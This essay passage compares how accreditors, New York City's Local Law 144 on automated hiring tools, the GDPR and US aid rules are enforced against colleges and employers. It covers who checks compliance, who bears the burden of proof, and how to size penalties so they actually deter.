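Accreditors encourage colleges to keep records, usually for good reasons. In its advice page *maintaining accrediation*, the Council on Occupational Education tells colleges to keep their documents ready as exhibits for visiting inspectors. It adds that one of the most common criticisms in these visits is a failure to hold advisory committee meetings and document them. A sensible college will therefore keep minutes, but it is much harder to document whether a meeting changed anything.

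An inspector can learn more from a college's records by comparing two that it keeps for different purposes. ACCSC (2026), an accreditor of career schools, did something like this when it put the Myotherapy Institute in Nebraska on probation in May. Its letter cited both one online student's numerous "makeup" hours and grade logs that showed the student handing in work late. A college can prepare either record for inspection, but keeping the two consistent for every student takes much more effort, especially if the college doesn't know which student the inspector will choose.

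The same method works for contacts. If the log shows 15 personal messages to a student who failed every quiz, the inspector can look for a reply, a change in the student's work, or a later message that responds to what the student wrote. AI can eventually fake these too, but not the hours the college paid people to work, which is why the California payroll records showed something that the colleges' own course records hadn't.

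### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

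The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define that word quite precisely. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including a person's judgement. An employer that gives software 30 percent of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the CV 35 percent and an interview 35 percent is therefore not covered by the law.

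Employers can thus avoid this law by involving humans, as they can under European data law, and each employer decides whether it has involved them enough. Outsiders can't see the weights. A company could announce the 30–35–35 formula and still interview only the applicants with the highest software scores. The software alone would then have rejected everyone else, so the law should cover the tool, but only the company would know that.

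For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The 373 employers without an audit report may have broken the law, used no software the law covers, or decided that the law didn't apply because their recruiters had enough influence. The researchers couldn't tell which, so they called the result "null compliance" rather than a violation.

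New York City made little effort to find violations of Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who never received a notice have little reason to suspect that software was involved. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

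The problem is that the city's definition, though more precise than anything in the UK's Article 22A, depends on something only the employer can observe. The city could have required every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement, and those that consider themselves exempt to give the reason. The 373 employers, which could say nothing under the actual law, would then have had to make a claim that an investigator could later prove false.

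Precision makes a rule easier to evade when the rule specifies something easy to produce, like a weekly message, or something hidden, like the weight given to a score. A precise rule is harder to evade if it requires spending that outsiders can verify, like a number of paid hours per student. Vague wording works best when somebody other than the provider interprets it. When providers interpret it alone, as the UK employers did when they described their tools as decision support, even honest ones tend to conclude that they comply.

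### Who checks, and who pays the checker

Enforcement differs between these laws far more than their wording does.

| Requirement | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Who must prove what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interaction rule | Education Department and its inspector general | Taxpayers | Auditors must show that the college crossed a 50 percent limit | Loss of all federal aid |
| Accreditation | Private accreditors | The colleges, through fees | Under a show-cause order, the college must prove that it meets the standards | Warnings and conditions, then loss of accreditation |
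| Local Law 144 | A city agency, mostly after complaints | Taxpayers; employers pay the bias auditors | The city must show that the law covers the tool | Up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones; each day can count separately |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Data-protection authorities and courts | Mostly taxpayers | The company must be able to demonstrate compliance | Up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
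| Illinois therapy law | State regulator | Mostly public funds | The state must show a violation | Up to $10,000 per violation |

Accreditors have the most obvious conflict of interest, because they depend on fees from the colleges they judge. A college that dislikes a decision can also look for another accreditor. Maestro College had applied to another accreditor in August 2025, seven months before the Council's first notice. Bias auditors under Local Law 144 have a similar conflict, because the employer chooses and pays them.

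Yet the accreditors in the Maestro case were the quickest enforcers in this comparison. The Council announced revocation 18 weeks after its first notice. The federal case against Saint Mary-of-the-Woods stayed open for more than seven years and ended with no penalty. Paying inspectors from public funds protects them from a college's influence but doesn't ensure that their department will act.

The burden of proof probably explains part of the difference. The inspector general's auditors had to build their case against Western Governors University course by course, using a term that nobody had defined. DEAC could tell Maestro University to produce the evidence, and if that evidence is inadequate in January 2027, DEAC doesn't have to prove anything further. The university must correct the problems within two years or one and a half times the length of its longest programme, whichever is shorter.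 DEAC can extend this for good cause, but never beyond three years.

A show-cause order also has immediate effects. Maestro University had seven business days to tell current and prospective students about the order, and DEAC expects a college to notify enrolled students individually as well as on its website. The university also had to arrange a teach-out agreement, under which another accredited institution would let its students finish if it closed. It remains accredited while the order is in force, and DEAC's *Institutions On Show Cause* still listed it in the autumn.

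Putting the burden on the provider can be unfair, especially to a small college with good teachers but poor records. It's easier to justify when the provider controls the evidence and the requirement is clear in advance. Neither condition held for job applicants in New York, who would have had to discover an employer's hidden tool before they could complain about it.

### Penalties that nobody imposes

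Under the American interaction rule, a college loses all its federal aid at the 50 percent limit but keeps its eligibility just below it, so a moderate amount of sham teaching carries very little penalty.

This fits the California case badly. If a district with 10,000 students employs the professor for three classes, those classes reach about 110 students, or 1.1 percent. Even if the professor never contacted any of them, the district would be far below the limit. The Department could question the aid paid to those students, but the famous penalty would not apply.

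For a large online university, the problem is reversed because the penalty is so big that officials hesitate to impose it. The Department cited unclear guidance when it let Western Governors University keep its $713 million in 2019, but enforcing the full penalty would also have risked closing a university with tens of thousands of students.

Students do get hurt when an all-or-nothing penalty takes effect. In December 2016 the Department withdrew recognition from ACICS, an accreditor of about 250 colleges. The Los Angeles Times' *Sage College closes abruptly amid dispute over accreditation* (2017) reports that students at one of these colleges had heard in October that they would have 18 months, but it closed just before their final exams. One student, a single mother training as a court reporter, had $23,000 in student loans. Other colleges had time to adjust. Peloton College, for example,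 moved from ACICS to the Council on Occupational Education in 2018.

Officials who remember such closures have good reason to prefer a smaller penalty if they have one. In October 2026 an advisory committee recommended that the Department stop recognising an accreditor of cosmetology schools. Moody (2026) reported in *ED Restricts Membership for Cosmetology Accreditor* that senior officials instead barred it from adding members and warned of harsher penalties if it didn't fix its problems. The accreditor lost something it wanted and no student had to leave a school, though critics could call the penalty lenient.

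Limiting growth is an especially suitable response to nominal human presence. The provider profits by spreading one instructor or reviewer over more and more people, so stopping new enrolment removes that profit without cutting off anyone already enrolled. YourPace's accreditor used a mild version of this limit when it required approval for new programmes.

A penalty deters a provider only if the expected loss is more than the provider saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a college saves $2 million a year by leaving its online students to software. If it could lose $100 million in federal aid but sees only a 1 percent chance that officials will take the money, its expected loss is $1 million, and it still saves money by neglecting the students. A $5 million penalty with a 60 percent chance of enforcement has an expected cost of $3 million, which is more than the college saves. The smaller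 penalty protects students better because officials are more willing to use it.

Penalties can also be too small. New York's $500 penalty for a first violation is less than many employers would pay for a bias audit. Penalties accrue daily, so the total could become substantial, but an employer that has never seen the city enforce the law won't expect that to happen.

A middle option is to recover the aid for only the courses that nobody taught properly. If the 110 students at one California district each received $700 in aid for a class, the district would owe $77,000. That may be too little to deter it. Suppose proper teaching in those classes would have cost an extra $20,000 and the district thinks it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. Its expected repayment is $15,400, so it saves money by not teaching them properly. Doubling the repayment to $154,000 raises the expected cost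 to $30,800, which makes proper teaching the cheaper choice.

Officials could collect $154,000 without closing a college. They would need to take it from the college rather than from students' grants, because otherwise students who told an inspector that nobody had taught them would be billed as a result.
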